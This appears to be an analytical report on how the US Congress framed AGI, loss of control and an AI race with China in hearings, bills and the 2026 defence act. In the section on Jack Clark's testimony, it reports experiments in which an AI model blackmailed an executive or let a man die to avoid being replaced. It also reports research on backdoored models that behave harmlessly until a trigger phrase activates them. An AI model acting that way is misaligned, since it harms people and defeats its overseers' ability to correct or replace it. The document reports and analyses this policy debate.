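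In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues, Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich, published a roadmap for AI policy. In the passage on AGI, which Wasil and Durgin reproduce, the senators acknowledge that people do not widely agree on what AGI is or how to tell when it has arrived. They encourage the relevant Senate committees to define AGI better with the help of experts, assess how likely it is and how large its risks would be, and base a policy on the answers.

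The passage put AGI on the Senate's agenda cautiously. Senators could accept it whether they thought AGI was imminent or a fantasy. It assigns no blame and proposes no remedy beyond study, so it barely amounts to a frame in Entman's sense. It also only encouraged committees, which were free to ignore it. Young had co-sponsored the 2017 bill that defined AGI, and more than six years later he was asking committees to start on a definition again.

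In 2024, four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, were more specific about catastrophe. They published a framework for extreme AI risks, warning that AI could one day help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. In the passage that Wasil and Durgin quote, the senators warn about terrorists and foreign adversaries using AI but do not mention AI escaping its developers' control. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so we cannot tell from their collection how many senators held such views.

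### Leach's reading of the six hearings

The subcommittee's third hearing, in September 2023, was about legislation, the fourth was about journalism, and the fifth was about election deepfakes. By the sixth, called "Insiders' Perspectives" and held in September 2024, witnesses were testifying under oath about when AGI might arrive. The witnesses at that hearing were William Saunders, formerly on OpenAI's technical staff; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google AI researcher; Helen Toner of Georgetown University; and David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley.

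Leach's study covers all six hearings and about 15 hours of testimony. She coded participants' statements in passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes. While coding, she wrote memos about what understandings of AI the participants shared. Two writers on power guided what she looked for. Langdon Winner argued that common beliefs about technology can hide its politics, and Steven Lukes argued that power can work by shaping what people think their interests are.

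Her description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry needs some qualification. She writes that ten of sixteen participants represented industry, but her appendix lists 21 people. It places eight purely in the technology industry and three, including Bengio and Marcus, partly in it, and lists two as former industry insiders. The industry share is therefore between 38 and 62 percent, depending on whether it includes people partly in industry and former insiders such as Saunders, who had left OpenAI. The appendix more clearly supports her concern about missing voices, since it includes nobody from a trade union, although Blumenthal had called the loss of jobs his biggest nightmare.

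Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators adopted. One was that AI would bring tremendous benefits. Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer but admitted that current systems could not. By July, Blumenthal was listing "curing cancer" among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Russell told senators that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion but did not explain the figure at the hearing. Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the American stock market.

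Another belief was that AI was inevitable. William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said in September 2023 that the genie was "already out of the bottle". Blumenthal compared AI development to a gold rush and did not think a pause would happen. The last was what Leach calls "AI nationalism", the idea that American companies building AI serve the country's values and interests. Rijul Gupta, who ran the company DeepMedia, contrasted China's "state-driven" approach to technology with America's "market-driven" one and cautioned senators against copying Chinese regulation.

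She concludes that all three beliefs depend on claims about the future. They let people discount the harm AI already does, including discrimination, faulty outputs and heavy energy use, because enormous future benefits are supposed to outweigh it. She also finds the beliefs inconsistent, since industry witnesses described AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that strict rules might stunt it.

Leach's quotations show that senators as well as executives expressed these ideas. Her claim that the senators learned them from industry is less convincing. Booker said in May that there was no way to put the genie back, four months before Dally used the same image, and Ted Cruz had linked American leadership in AI with competition from China in 2016. Some of her readings are also open to dispute. She cites Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on "an American way of putting things in place" as an example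 of nationalism, just before introducing Gupta's case for a hands-off approach, but Klobuchar was asking Congress to put in guardrails. Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI's development or limit its makers' power. Both opposed a pause, but Altman had agreed that an agency should be able to revoke a company's licence, and Blumenthal wanted compulsory licensing and audits.

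A second coder might have caught such cases, but Leach does not report using one. She also does not say how many passages fell under each theme, so readers cannot tell whether inevitability came up constantly or in a few memorable remarks. The choice of hearings also limits the study, because Blumenthal and Hawley led this subcommittee throughout and both were unusually hostile to large technology companies. The hearings are good evidence of how one active group of senators talked about AI, but not of how the whole Senate did.

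### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics objected at the time that talk of extinction drew attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. Congress has limited time, and discussing hypothetical machines leaves less of it for scams and biased hiring software. Companies might welcome the change of subject, because warnings about godlike AI make their products sound impressive and make the need for regulation seem distant. Leach makes a related complaint, but she blames promises of future benefits more than warnings of doom.

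Montgomery made a version of this objection in May, when she was asked about the perils of a new agency and named the risk of "not holding companies accountable for the harms that they're causing today". IBM had its own reason to emphasize current harms, since she was arguing against a new agency and for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on the technology itself.

The usual reply was that Congress could deal with both current and future risks. Marcus, who spoke at length about chatbots giving bad medical advice, wanted money for short-term and long-term safety research. Altman thought it "appropriate" that the May hearing had concentrated on current risks, but asked senators to spend time on later ones too. In the House, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said that if thoughtful experts feared the end of humanity, even a one-in-a-thousand chance was too large to ignore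 (quoted in Wasil and Durgin).

The objection is weak as a claim about how senators used their time in these hearings. The May session was mostly about present harms, and two of the six hearings were entirely about journalism and election deepfakes. Even in July, the first questions after Russell's testimony were about the next election.

The objection is stronger when it concerns which systems a law would cover. Altman told Hirono that his licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". Congress could have adopted it in full without requiring a license for any chatbot then on sale. He separately supported labels on AI-generated images and clearer consumer protection. Blumenthal and Hawley began with the products people were already using. Between the May and July hearings, they introduced a bill that would have denied AI companies Section 230 protection, so that people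 harmed by AI could sue its makers.

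## How did AGI become a matter of competition with China in the US Congress?

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called on the United States to race to AGI. The commission is an advisory body that Congress created, and it reports to Congress every year on how trade and competition with China affect American security. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its members, who are not legislators. Over the next 13 months, the idea of a race with China for AGI spread from the commission's report to congressional hearings and then, in a much weaker form, into law.

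### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The commission put AGI first among its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. It wanted Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Private companies would do much of the work on AGI. Snider (2024), in *The New Cold War*, described the plan as a public-private partnership that would treat AGI as a national security priority.

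MeriTalk quotes the commission as defining AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". "Usurp" looks like a slip for "surpass", which appears in another copy of the text. The definition contains two different thresholds, so Congress would have had trouble telling when the programme had succeeded. A system that equalled people in every domain would meet the first, but only one that beat the best person at every task would meet the second, which is closer to superintelligence.

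The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission based its case for hurrying on a general claim about technology. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of its report, argues that whichever country leads in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor", especially when the first country to develop a technology gains an advantage and the second may never catch up. If AGI is such a technology, being first matters a great deal, but the claim does not establish that China was trying to build AGI. The commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) lists six public hearings that year, with 59 expert witnesses. One hearing was about emerging technologies, and the others covered subjects such as consumer products, stockpiling and the Middle East.

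Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, said when the report came out that "China is racing towards AGI". Critics replied that the report, nearly 800 pages long, mentioned AGI only a few times, always in passages recommending an American programme, and gave no evidence of a Chinese one. China's 2017 national plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but its targets were for the size of the industry, which a country could meet with factory robots and face recognition. Critics also found basic errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. Some feared that if the US openly declared a race to AGI, China would have a reason to start one.

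The commission's mistakes matter less than its lack of evidence that China is racing to build AGI, since it can misname a chatbot and still be right that AGI would be enormously important. The 2017 plan is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted seven years later, but anyone proposing a wartime programme should be able to show that the other side is pursuing the same goal. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission as saying the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. According to Snider, the commission said the United States had an advantage in advanced chips, computing power, AI models and data, which are the main things a country would need to build AGI. The Decoder's headline attributes the plan to Congress, which had only received it.

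### The commissioners' defence after DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best public models on reasoning tests. Axios then interviewed two of the commissioners. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI programme to his colleagues, said he had told them that China's progress could surprise them at any moment. He did not want to wait for American intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they had thought.

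DeepSeek's R1 showed that a Chinese company could nearly match existing models, which weakened the belief that American companies had a comfortable lead. That seemed to prove Kuiken right, but it was not evidence that the Chinese government had a crash programme to build AGI. Kuiken's reasoning also doesn't depend on such evidence, because someone who always expects a surprise can treat a lack of warning as a reason to hurry.

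When Axios asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would "rather have the United States government with this capability" than China's. His reply addressed who should own AGI rather than whether its owner could control it. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" that the country would have to confront. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, said he was not worried that Congress and the Trump administration were pulling away from regulation. He would worry more if Americans were "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

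By June, members of the House were using DeepSeek to support several accusations. At a hearing on 25 June, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican in the chair, said that DeepSeek had "distilled" American models, meaning that it had trained its own model on their answers. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that DeepSeek stored users' data in China and had used American chips. He also showed that DeepSeek's model would write a blog post promoting anorexia, which Anthropic's Claude had refused to do. Mark Beall, a witness, called DeepSeek "our Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

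These accusations were not about AGI, but they made China look dishonest and close behind the United States, which made a race seem urgent. But the charge of copying is hard to reconcile with the fear that China will reach AGI first. Thomas Mahnken, another witness, called China a "fast follower" whose innovation system draws on other countries' work. If he is right, a faster American programme would also give China more to copy, unless the companies involved could keep their discoveries secret.

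### Altman returns to the Senate

Ted Cruz, who had warned in 2016 against ceding leadership in AI, chaired the full Senate Commerce Committee by 2025. On 8 May that year he held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. All four were executives of companies that stood to gain if the United States built AI faster. The panel had no counterpart to Gary Marcus, who told senators in May 2023 that Altman had not answered their question about his worst fear.

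Most of the discussion was about what American companies needed to stay ahead, including electricity, data centres, chips, skilled workers and light regulation. Little of it was about loss of control, which had been a central subject of the July 2023 hearing. Altman's advice had changed too. In 2023 he had proposed an agency to license the most capable models, but now he said it would be "disastrous" to make companies get the government's approval before releasing powerful AI.

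In 2023, senators treated AI companies as possible successors to the social media companies that had harmed children, but in 2025 they treated the same industry as representing the United States in a competition with China. The difference is partly due to the choice of committee, because the 2025 discussion took place in the Commerce Committee, which is responsible for industry, while a subcommittee on privacy and law held the 2023 hearings. Republicans had also taken control of the Senate by then.

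### A rogue machine or an obedient one?

The House Select Committee on Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party held the June hearing. Moolenaar opened by comparing AI to the space race, with "algorithms, compute, and data" in place of rockets. Superintelligence was a more surprising topic for this committee than a race with China. Of the 14 members who spoke, four mentioned AGI or superintelligence by name: the Democrats Krishnamoorthi, Ritchie Torres of New York and Jill Tokuda of Hawaii, and the Republican Neal Dunn of Florida. The others talked about AI in general.

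Krishnamoorthi introduced the subject with his clip from *The Matrix*, which he said showed "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He called the army a form of AGI. He then said, without giving evidence, that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI", which he said would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us".

These two dangers differ because the machines in the film obey nobody, while an AGI that spied on Americans for the Chinese government would be doing what its owners wanted. Better control would prevent the first danger but could make the second worse, because a weapon that follows orders is more useful to a government. Krishnamoorthi combined the two, so the clip made the contest with China more frightening, even though China's government would be as helpless as anyone else in the film's world.

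His remedy, however, applied to both countries. He mentioned a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to "build a bunker before we release AGI", and said he would rather have safer AI than bunkers. "Whether it is American AI or Chinese AI," he said, nobody should release it until "we know it is safe". He therefore did not see AI only as a race, since a rule against releasing unsafe systems might make the United States lose its lead.

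### Beall's two races

Beall had helped to launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now handled government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He told the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was with China, for commercial, military and political advantage, which he called "the ancient game of great power politics played with new pieces". The second was a race towards superintelligence. He said this was not a typical contest between nations, because people might lose control of the system regardless of who built it.

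He said the world could face a crisis if any nation, particularly a hostile one, developed superintelligence today. Such systems, he said, might destroy electricity grids, create incurable viruses or empty every bank account in the world. He proposed that the United States protect its technology from theft and smuggling, promote American AI at home and abroad through "deregulation and acceleration", and prepare for more powerful systems. To prepare, he wanted Congress to set up a classified programme to test models for signs that people could lose control of them or turn them into weapons. If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he wanted a "narrow dialogue with China" on reducing the risk.

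Beall's written statement, also published by the U.S. House of Representatives, goes further than his spoken remarks. He compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the superpowers stepped back from nuclear war. He also wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that "we may need a treaty", neither of which he said aloud. When he spoke, he changed "existential crisis" to "a crisis" and "it's not hyperbole" to "it might not be hyperbole", and added that the United States would not be sending China a Facebook friend request.

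Every change listed here made the speech easier for a committee of China critics to accept, though the changes may mean little, because witnesses often shorten or rephrase their statements. Members who had not read the written version missed the clearest sentence in his argument and could have concluded that the second race was a more dangerous version of the first and that the United States still had to win it.

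### Clark's case for winning safely

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee that winning the race to build powerful AI was "a necessary, but not sufficient, achievement". He spoke of a "country of geniuses in a data center" rather than AGI or superintelligence, and thought companies could build one by late 2026 or early 2027. He said that AI built in authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined" with authoritarianism, whatever its developers wanted.

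Clark's most striking evidence was about an American model, Claude Opus 4, which was Anthropic's newest. Anthropic had made it an assistant at a fictional company and given it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some versions of the test, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Clark stressed that this was an extreme experiment and that Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use. He said that models from every major AI company did similar things when tested. Krishnamoorthi later asked about a second experiment, and Clark confirmed that an AI in it could let a man die to avoid being replaced and sometimes did.

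Clark concluded that "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China". American models had misbehaved in the experiments, so the results do not support such a sharp distinction. They do support a claim about openness, since Anthropic published them and Americans could learn of the problem. Clark also said that when Anthropic studied DeepSeek's models, it found the same risks but not the precautions that American companies took. That was one company's assessment of a competitor, but his general point that outsiders would learn less about failures in Chinese laboratories is reasonable.

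Clark denied that safety would slow the country down. When Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, told him that safety and speed seemed to be "conflicting values", Clark replied that people buy cars because they have airbags and seat belts, so safety had made the car market bigger and would do the same for AI. The comparison is weak because a seat belt protects the person who pays for the car, while an AI that escapes its developers' control may harm people who never bought it, so customers have less reason to pay to prevent that. The law also required carmakers to fit seat belts.

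Later in the hearing, Clark came close to conceding Johnson's point. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether outside experts should have to verify certain high-risk AI systems. Clark said the question illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible". He thought it was too early to make such checks compulsory, because the government and industry first had to agree on what to test. He hoped they would have standard tests within a year.

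### What the members did with the warnings

Johnson's questions show how easily a warning about superintelligence could become an argument for speed. He said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then told Beall, "You noted that if we lose this race, it could trigger a global crisis," and concluded, "We have got to win." Johnson implied that winning would prevent the crisis, but Beall had said there could be a crisis if *any* nation built superintelligence, including the United States.

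He pressed the conflict between the frames further than anyone else. After Clark's answer about cars, he said, "I want to believe you are right," and asked Mahnken whether too much attention to safety could slow the country down. "Absolutely," said Mahnken, who suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk. Seven months earlier, however, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is some evidence against Mahnken's suspicion.

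Dunn's first question to Clark was about an American system, but within two answers they were discussing Chinese sabotage. Dunn asked about the blackmail experiment, said that he found "the idea that my computer could turn on me" concerning, and wanted to know whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies did this research and published it, and added that the severe risks could come from Chinese models. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that Anthropic had shown that a developer could train a model to seem harmless until a particular word or phrase set it off. Checking one model for such a trigger would take an Anthropic team about a month. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

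Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, raised one of the main technical worries without using the word superintelligence. He said AI systems would soon do their own research and write their own programming, sometimes "in ways" that "we can't control". But he asked how the United States could harness this ability while keeping it out of Chinese systems. Clark answered that nobody would want a successor designed by an AI that occasionally tried blackmail. Moran also asked for the "red line" that the Chinese must not cross. Beall put it at the point where a system at the level of AGI could build its own successors. The danger he described would begin at the same point for an American company. Moran agreed "absolutely", and then said the country had to win the race.

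Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions, mainly to address autonomous weapons and civilian casualties. He thought the United States would follow such rules anyway, but said "the concern is China", whose forces American rules could not bind. He also thought it would be hard to "regulate from behind", so the United States had to win the race first and then lead other countries towards common limits. Mahnken replied that the world was "so far from that" because nobody knew how AI would develop. Beall proposed superintelligence as one subject for international rules, saying that humans might one day be to AI as snails are to humans.

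Moulton's order of events would be reasonable if the leading country could stop safely once it was ahead. It works less well for superintelligence, because the danger might arrive as soon as a country wins the race.

Tokuda's questions were the hardest to reconcile with the idea of a race against China. She said that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats and that companies could not yet reliably manage the much simpler systems of 2025. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI, with consequences for the whole world "regardless of whether we get our own houses into order". She then asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI that every government would have to deal with. In that case the United States and China would have a common enemy. She had run out of time, so she asked the witnesses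 to answer in writing.

Torres compared the contest with China to the race between the United States and Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb. He said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else, but he did not mention that the country might lose control of it. His immediate purpose was to oppose a budget bill that would cut tax credits for clean energy, arguing that AI needed the electricity. Clark thought the comparison was partly wrong because private companies had built the most advanced AI.

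The history of the bomb also supports racing less than Torres suggested. The Americans overestimated the German programme, which never came close to producing a weapon. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested a bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States.

### Speed, restraint or agreement?

Beall's argument is easiest to test with numbers. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that only the United States and China could build superintelligence. If the United States is careful, it has a 60 percent chance of being first, and whoever is first has a 20 percent chance of losing control. If it rushes, its chance of being first rises to 80 percent. But both countries now do less testing, so the chance that the winner loses control rises to 40 percent. In the careful case, the chance that the United States is first and stays in control is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent. The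 other results follow in the same way:

| Outcome | Careful | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| United States first and in control | 48% | 48% |
| China first and in control | 32% | 12% |
| Nobody in control | 20% | 40% |

With these figures, rushing does not raise the chance of a controlled American superintelligence. It makes a Chinese one less likely but doubles the chance of a system that nobody controls. Whether rushing is worthwhile depends on which of those two outcomes is worse. Kuiken's answer to Axios suggests that he feared Chinese control more, while Beall's written statement suggests that he was more afraid of an uncontrolled system.

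The result also depends on how much rushing increases the risk of losing control. If it raised that risk only from 20 to 25 percent, the chance of a controlled American superintelligence would rise to 60 percent, and the case for speed would be much stronger. Nobody at the hearing estimated either number.

Beall does not clearly support restraint by the United States alone. If any country's superintelligence could be disastrous, an American pause would still leave everyone exposed to a Chinese one. His partial answer is that the United States could slow China down, mainly by denying it advanced chips, and use the extra time to be careful. A country with a 12-month lead could spend six months on testing and still be ahead. But this works only if the problem of control can be solved within the lead. If it would take five years, both countries would have to wait.

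Agreement with China is therefore the remedy that best fits the second race, though it is also the hardest to achieve. Beall made it conditional on "appropriate verification measures" but did not tell the committee what those would be. Mahnken had explained that controls on nuclear weapons worked fairly well because a small group of people held a well-defined set of materials and knowledge. Governments could perhaps count large collections of chips in a similar way, but people can copy a stolen or published model because it is only a file.

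The other difficulty is that Beall's two races use the same companies, chips and models. His plan for the first race was to accelerate and deregulate, which could also bring superintelligence closer. The plan is consistent only if someone can say where ordinary competition ends. His answer to Moran suggests that the US should compete hard on AI up to the point where systems can build their own successors, and agree with China not to go beyond it. He did not present this as a single proposal, and no member asked him how the two parts of his plan would work together.

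### The AGI Safety Act

Krishnamoorthi announced at the hearing that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. It would require AGI "to be aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to people. *You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress*, a later post on the online forum LessWrong, noted that he had not yet introduced the bill.

He called the two requirements "just common sense", but people disagree about values, and researchers have no accepted test for whether a system has learned them. Beall told the same committee that AI systems are "grown" and that nobody can work out in detail how they behave. Laws that apply to people rely partly on punishment, so Congress would have to decide whether a company should answer for its AI's crimes. An American law could stop an American company from releasing an unsafe system but could not stop the Chinese push that Krishnamoorthi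 had warned about a minute earlier.

He and Moolenaar introduced a more limited bill on the day of the hearing to keep the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models. Congress later acted on a similar concern in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

### AGI in the defence act

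Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so members attach many smaller proposals to it. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced one of these, the U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), on 31 July 2025. It would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" of senior Pentagon officials. AIP's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025) reports that the bill had one co-sponsor, a Democrat. Rounds had helped write the Senate's 2024 roadmap, which asked committees to define AGI, and his bill defined it as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* lists a committee of the same name in a version of the defence bill.

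Rounds's bill came closer to describing AGI as a race than the law that followed. It would have required the committee to assess the progress of America's adversaries "towards the goal" of AGI, which implies that they have that goal. The committee would also have written a strategy for the Pentagon to adopt AGI and considered ways to pay for it, including loans, loan guarantees and commitments to buy. This was far smaller than a Manhattan Project, but it reflected the commission's assumption that the government should want AGI and help companies supply it.

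The final text, which the U.S. Congress enacted in December as section 1535, replaces "Artificial General Intelligence" with "Artificial Intelligence Futures" in the committee's name and drops both the list of loans and other funding methods and the definition of AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) relied on a definition from IBM to explain the term to readers. The committee must now study "any pursuit or development" of AGI by adversaries, wording that leaves open whether they are pursuing or developing it at all.

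Congress also added language about control. Rounds had asked for "ethical and policy guardrails", and the enacted section also requires technical ones, to keep "appropriate human decision making" where practical and prevent misuse. The committee must consider how commanders will keep oversight of their missions when they use AI, and whether people will be able to override it. These additions come from military concerns about command, and they do not mention an AI system that resists being overruled, which was the fear behind Beall's second race. The committee must also prepare defences against an enemy's use of AGI. The section therefore combines competition with a mild version of concern about control, and makes both subjects of study.

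The votes on the act are weak evidence of support for this section, because members were voting on the whole of defence policy. The House passed the final version by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, and President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the act, many meant to speed up adoption of the technology.

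Another provision, section 1513, shows that Congress had not settled the conflict Johnson raised. It directs the Pentagon to write security rules for its AI contractors and to weigh the benefits of those rules against the downside of "slowing down" AI development. Three weeks after the act became law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

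The steering committee has no staff or budget of its own. It has to meet only once every three months, so Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. They think the committee could push the Pentagon to prepare for AGI, but also that busy officials might hand the work to subordinates and produce a report that merely satisfies Congress. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth to ask for a briefing on plans for the committee and suggested that it look at AI competition with China. The Pentagon had until 1 April to set up the committee. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues knew of no public document showing whether it had done so, though the act does not require an announcement.

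## What policies does the language of a race with China support?

By January 2026, members of both parties in Congress were routinely saying that the United States had to win an AI race with China, but they used the race to argue for different policies. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 14 January, one Republican cited it as a reason to produce more coal, and the Republican chair cited it as a reason to keep advanced chips out of China. The committee's senior Democrat used it to criticise President Trump's trade talks. Other members have used it to oppose new rules for AI companies.

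The premise that "we must win" can support all these policies because it does not specify what would help. Each argument also needs evidence that its policy would put the United States further ahead, and by enough to outweigh the policy's drawbacks, but members usually left this evidence out.

### Fewer rules for AI companies

Senator Ted Cruz said, when announcing a hearing he chaired in May 2025, that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a paper by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes him alongside lobbyists who used the same argument for pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. The head of a technology trade group said that a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation was "important in the race against China". The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July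 2025 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

Complying with many different state laws costs companies money, but the argument for pre-emption also assumes that these laws slow the research that would keep the United States ahead. Some states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections, for example, and a company could obey one without delaying its next model. A ten-year moratorium on all state AI regulation is therefore much broader than this argument supports.

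The argument also assumes that Chinese developers are freer than American ones. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had criticised race language in 2018, and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, disputed this in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that the Chinese government had been working on a national AI law since 2023 and that Chinese developers censor their models on politics to satisfy regulators. These examples do not show that Chinese rules are stricter overall, but anyone who says that regulation will make the United States lose the race should compare both countries' rules.

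### Permits, coal and minerals

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in January 2026 that the United States "is in an AI arms race with China" while his committee was considering a bill to let the president waive some environmental requirements for refineries that process critical minerals, which chipmakers need. Roll Call reports that he made a similar argument at a September 2025 hearing on broadband permits, comparing how fast the two countries built high-speed railways. He added that he did not want to "just do what China does".

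Andy Barr, another Kentucky Republican, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the United States was "on the precipice of losing the AI race" because China was building coal-fired power plants. He wanted more coal to power American data centres. Jake Ellzey, a Texas Republican, told a small business subcommittee the same month that investment in "advanced energy solutions" for data centres would keep the country competitive.

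Data centres use a great deal of electricity, so these arguments have some basis. Barr's evidence supports building more power plants, but not coal plants in particular. In June 2025, the Democrat Ritchie Torres had cited the same need for electricity to argue that Congress should keep tax credits for clean energy. Barr represents a state with a coal industry and would have had reasons to support coal even without a race with China.

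Guthrie's argument depends on more steps. Fewer environmental rules would have to lead to more refineries, then to more minerals, more chips and better AI. Refineries take years to build, so his bill could help in a long industrial competition but would do little in a short race to AGI, which some AI executives expected within a few years.

Talk of a race with China may also help members defend data centres to voters. Dan Cassino, who runs a university poll, told Roll Call that it could make the centres "more palatable" to Republicans, though many voters blamed them for rising energy prices.

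### Should American companies sell China their chips?

Nvidia designs many of the chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI. On 3 December 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and Republican senators to argue for selling more of these chips to China. Huang said he supported export controls but believed they had not slowed China's progress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). He also argued that restrictions would only help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei.

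The next day six senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act. The bill would have required the government, for at least 30 months, to refuse licences to sell China any chips more powerful than those it already allowed. One sponsor, the Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts, said the United States led the race largely because of its "dominance of global compute power". Another, the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons, wanted the world's infrastructure to run "on the American tech stack", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

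David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, defined winning the race in almost the same words as Coons. He said it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026. But he reached the opposite conclusion about chip exports, because he thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to make its own.

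They disagreed about how China would respond. Stephan Lang, a former US ambassador for technology policy, told Roll Call that one approach tries to prevent China from developing technologies and the other tries to make it depend on American ones. The first works only if China cannot soon replace the chips it is denied, and the second only if China stays dependent after it has bought enough of them.

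#### The January hearing and the chip bills

The Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on 14 January 2026 called "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". Its chair, the Florida Republican Brian Mast, supported denying China AI chips. He said AI already helped run military command systems, surveillance and cyber operations, and that dominance in AI could decide "who strikes first", according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn China AI chip access risks security edge*.

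Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that selling China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, would "supercharge" its military modernisation. He did not think a promise of civilian use would help, because Chinese companies work closely with the armed forces. Jon Finer, who served in the Biden administration, also supported export controls. A third witness, the economist Oren Cass, called denying adversaries this computing power a matter of national security, a message he said he had copied "verbatim" from the Trump administration.

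Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that America "must lead the AI race" and said this was why the administration's policy alarmed him. Trump had allowed some chip exports, and Meeks accused him of using export controls as a "bargaining chip" in tariff negotiations. Two days earlier, Meeks and the Rhode Island Democrat Gabe Amo had written to the Commerce Secretary to object to the sales.

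A week later the committee approved Mast's AI Overwatch Act. The bill would require the government to review exports of high-end chips with military uses, keep those chips from adversaries' armed forces and encourage allies to rely on American AI, according to W.Media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026). It would also give Congress more oversight of the sales. The committee later approved the Chip Security Act, which would require certain chips to have a way of verifying their location so that officials could detect smuggling. A third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict exports of chipmaking tools.

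#### The June and December hearings

At a hearing on AI and "American dominance" on 11 June 2026, members of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, again used fear of China to argue both for the controls and against them. The chair, the South Carolina Republican Tim Scott, said the country could not let China gain "a technological edge". Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat, complained that companies were sending China millions more American chips. David Feith, a witness from the Hudson Institute, urged Congress to pass all three bills. But several Republican senators warned that restricting American companies too aggressively could help their Chinese competitors, IANS reports.

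Huang returned to the committee on 3 December 2026, this time to answer questions in public about chip smuggling. He told senators that "America must win the global AI competition", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He said he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled to China, but denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

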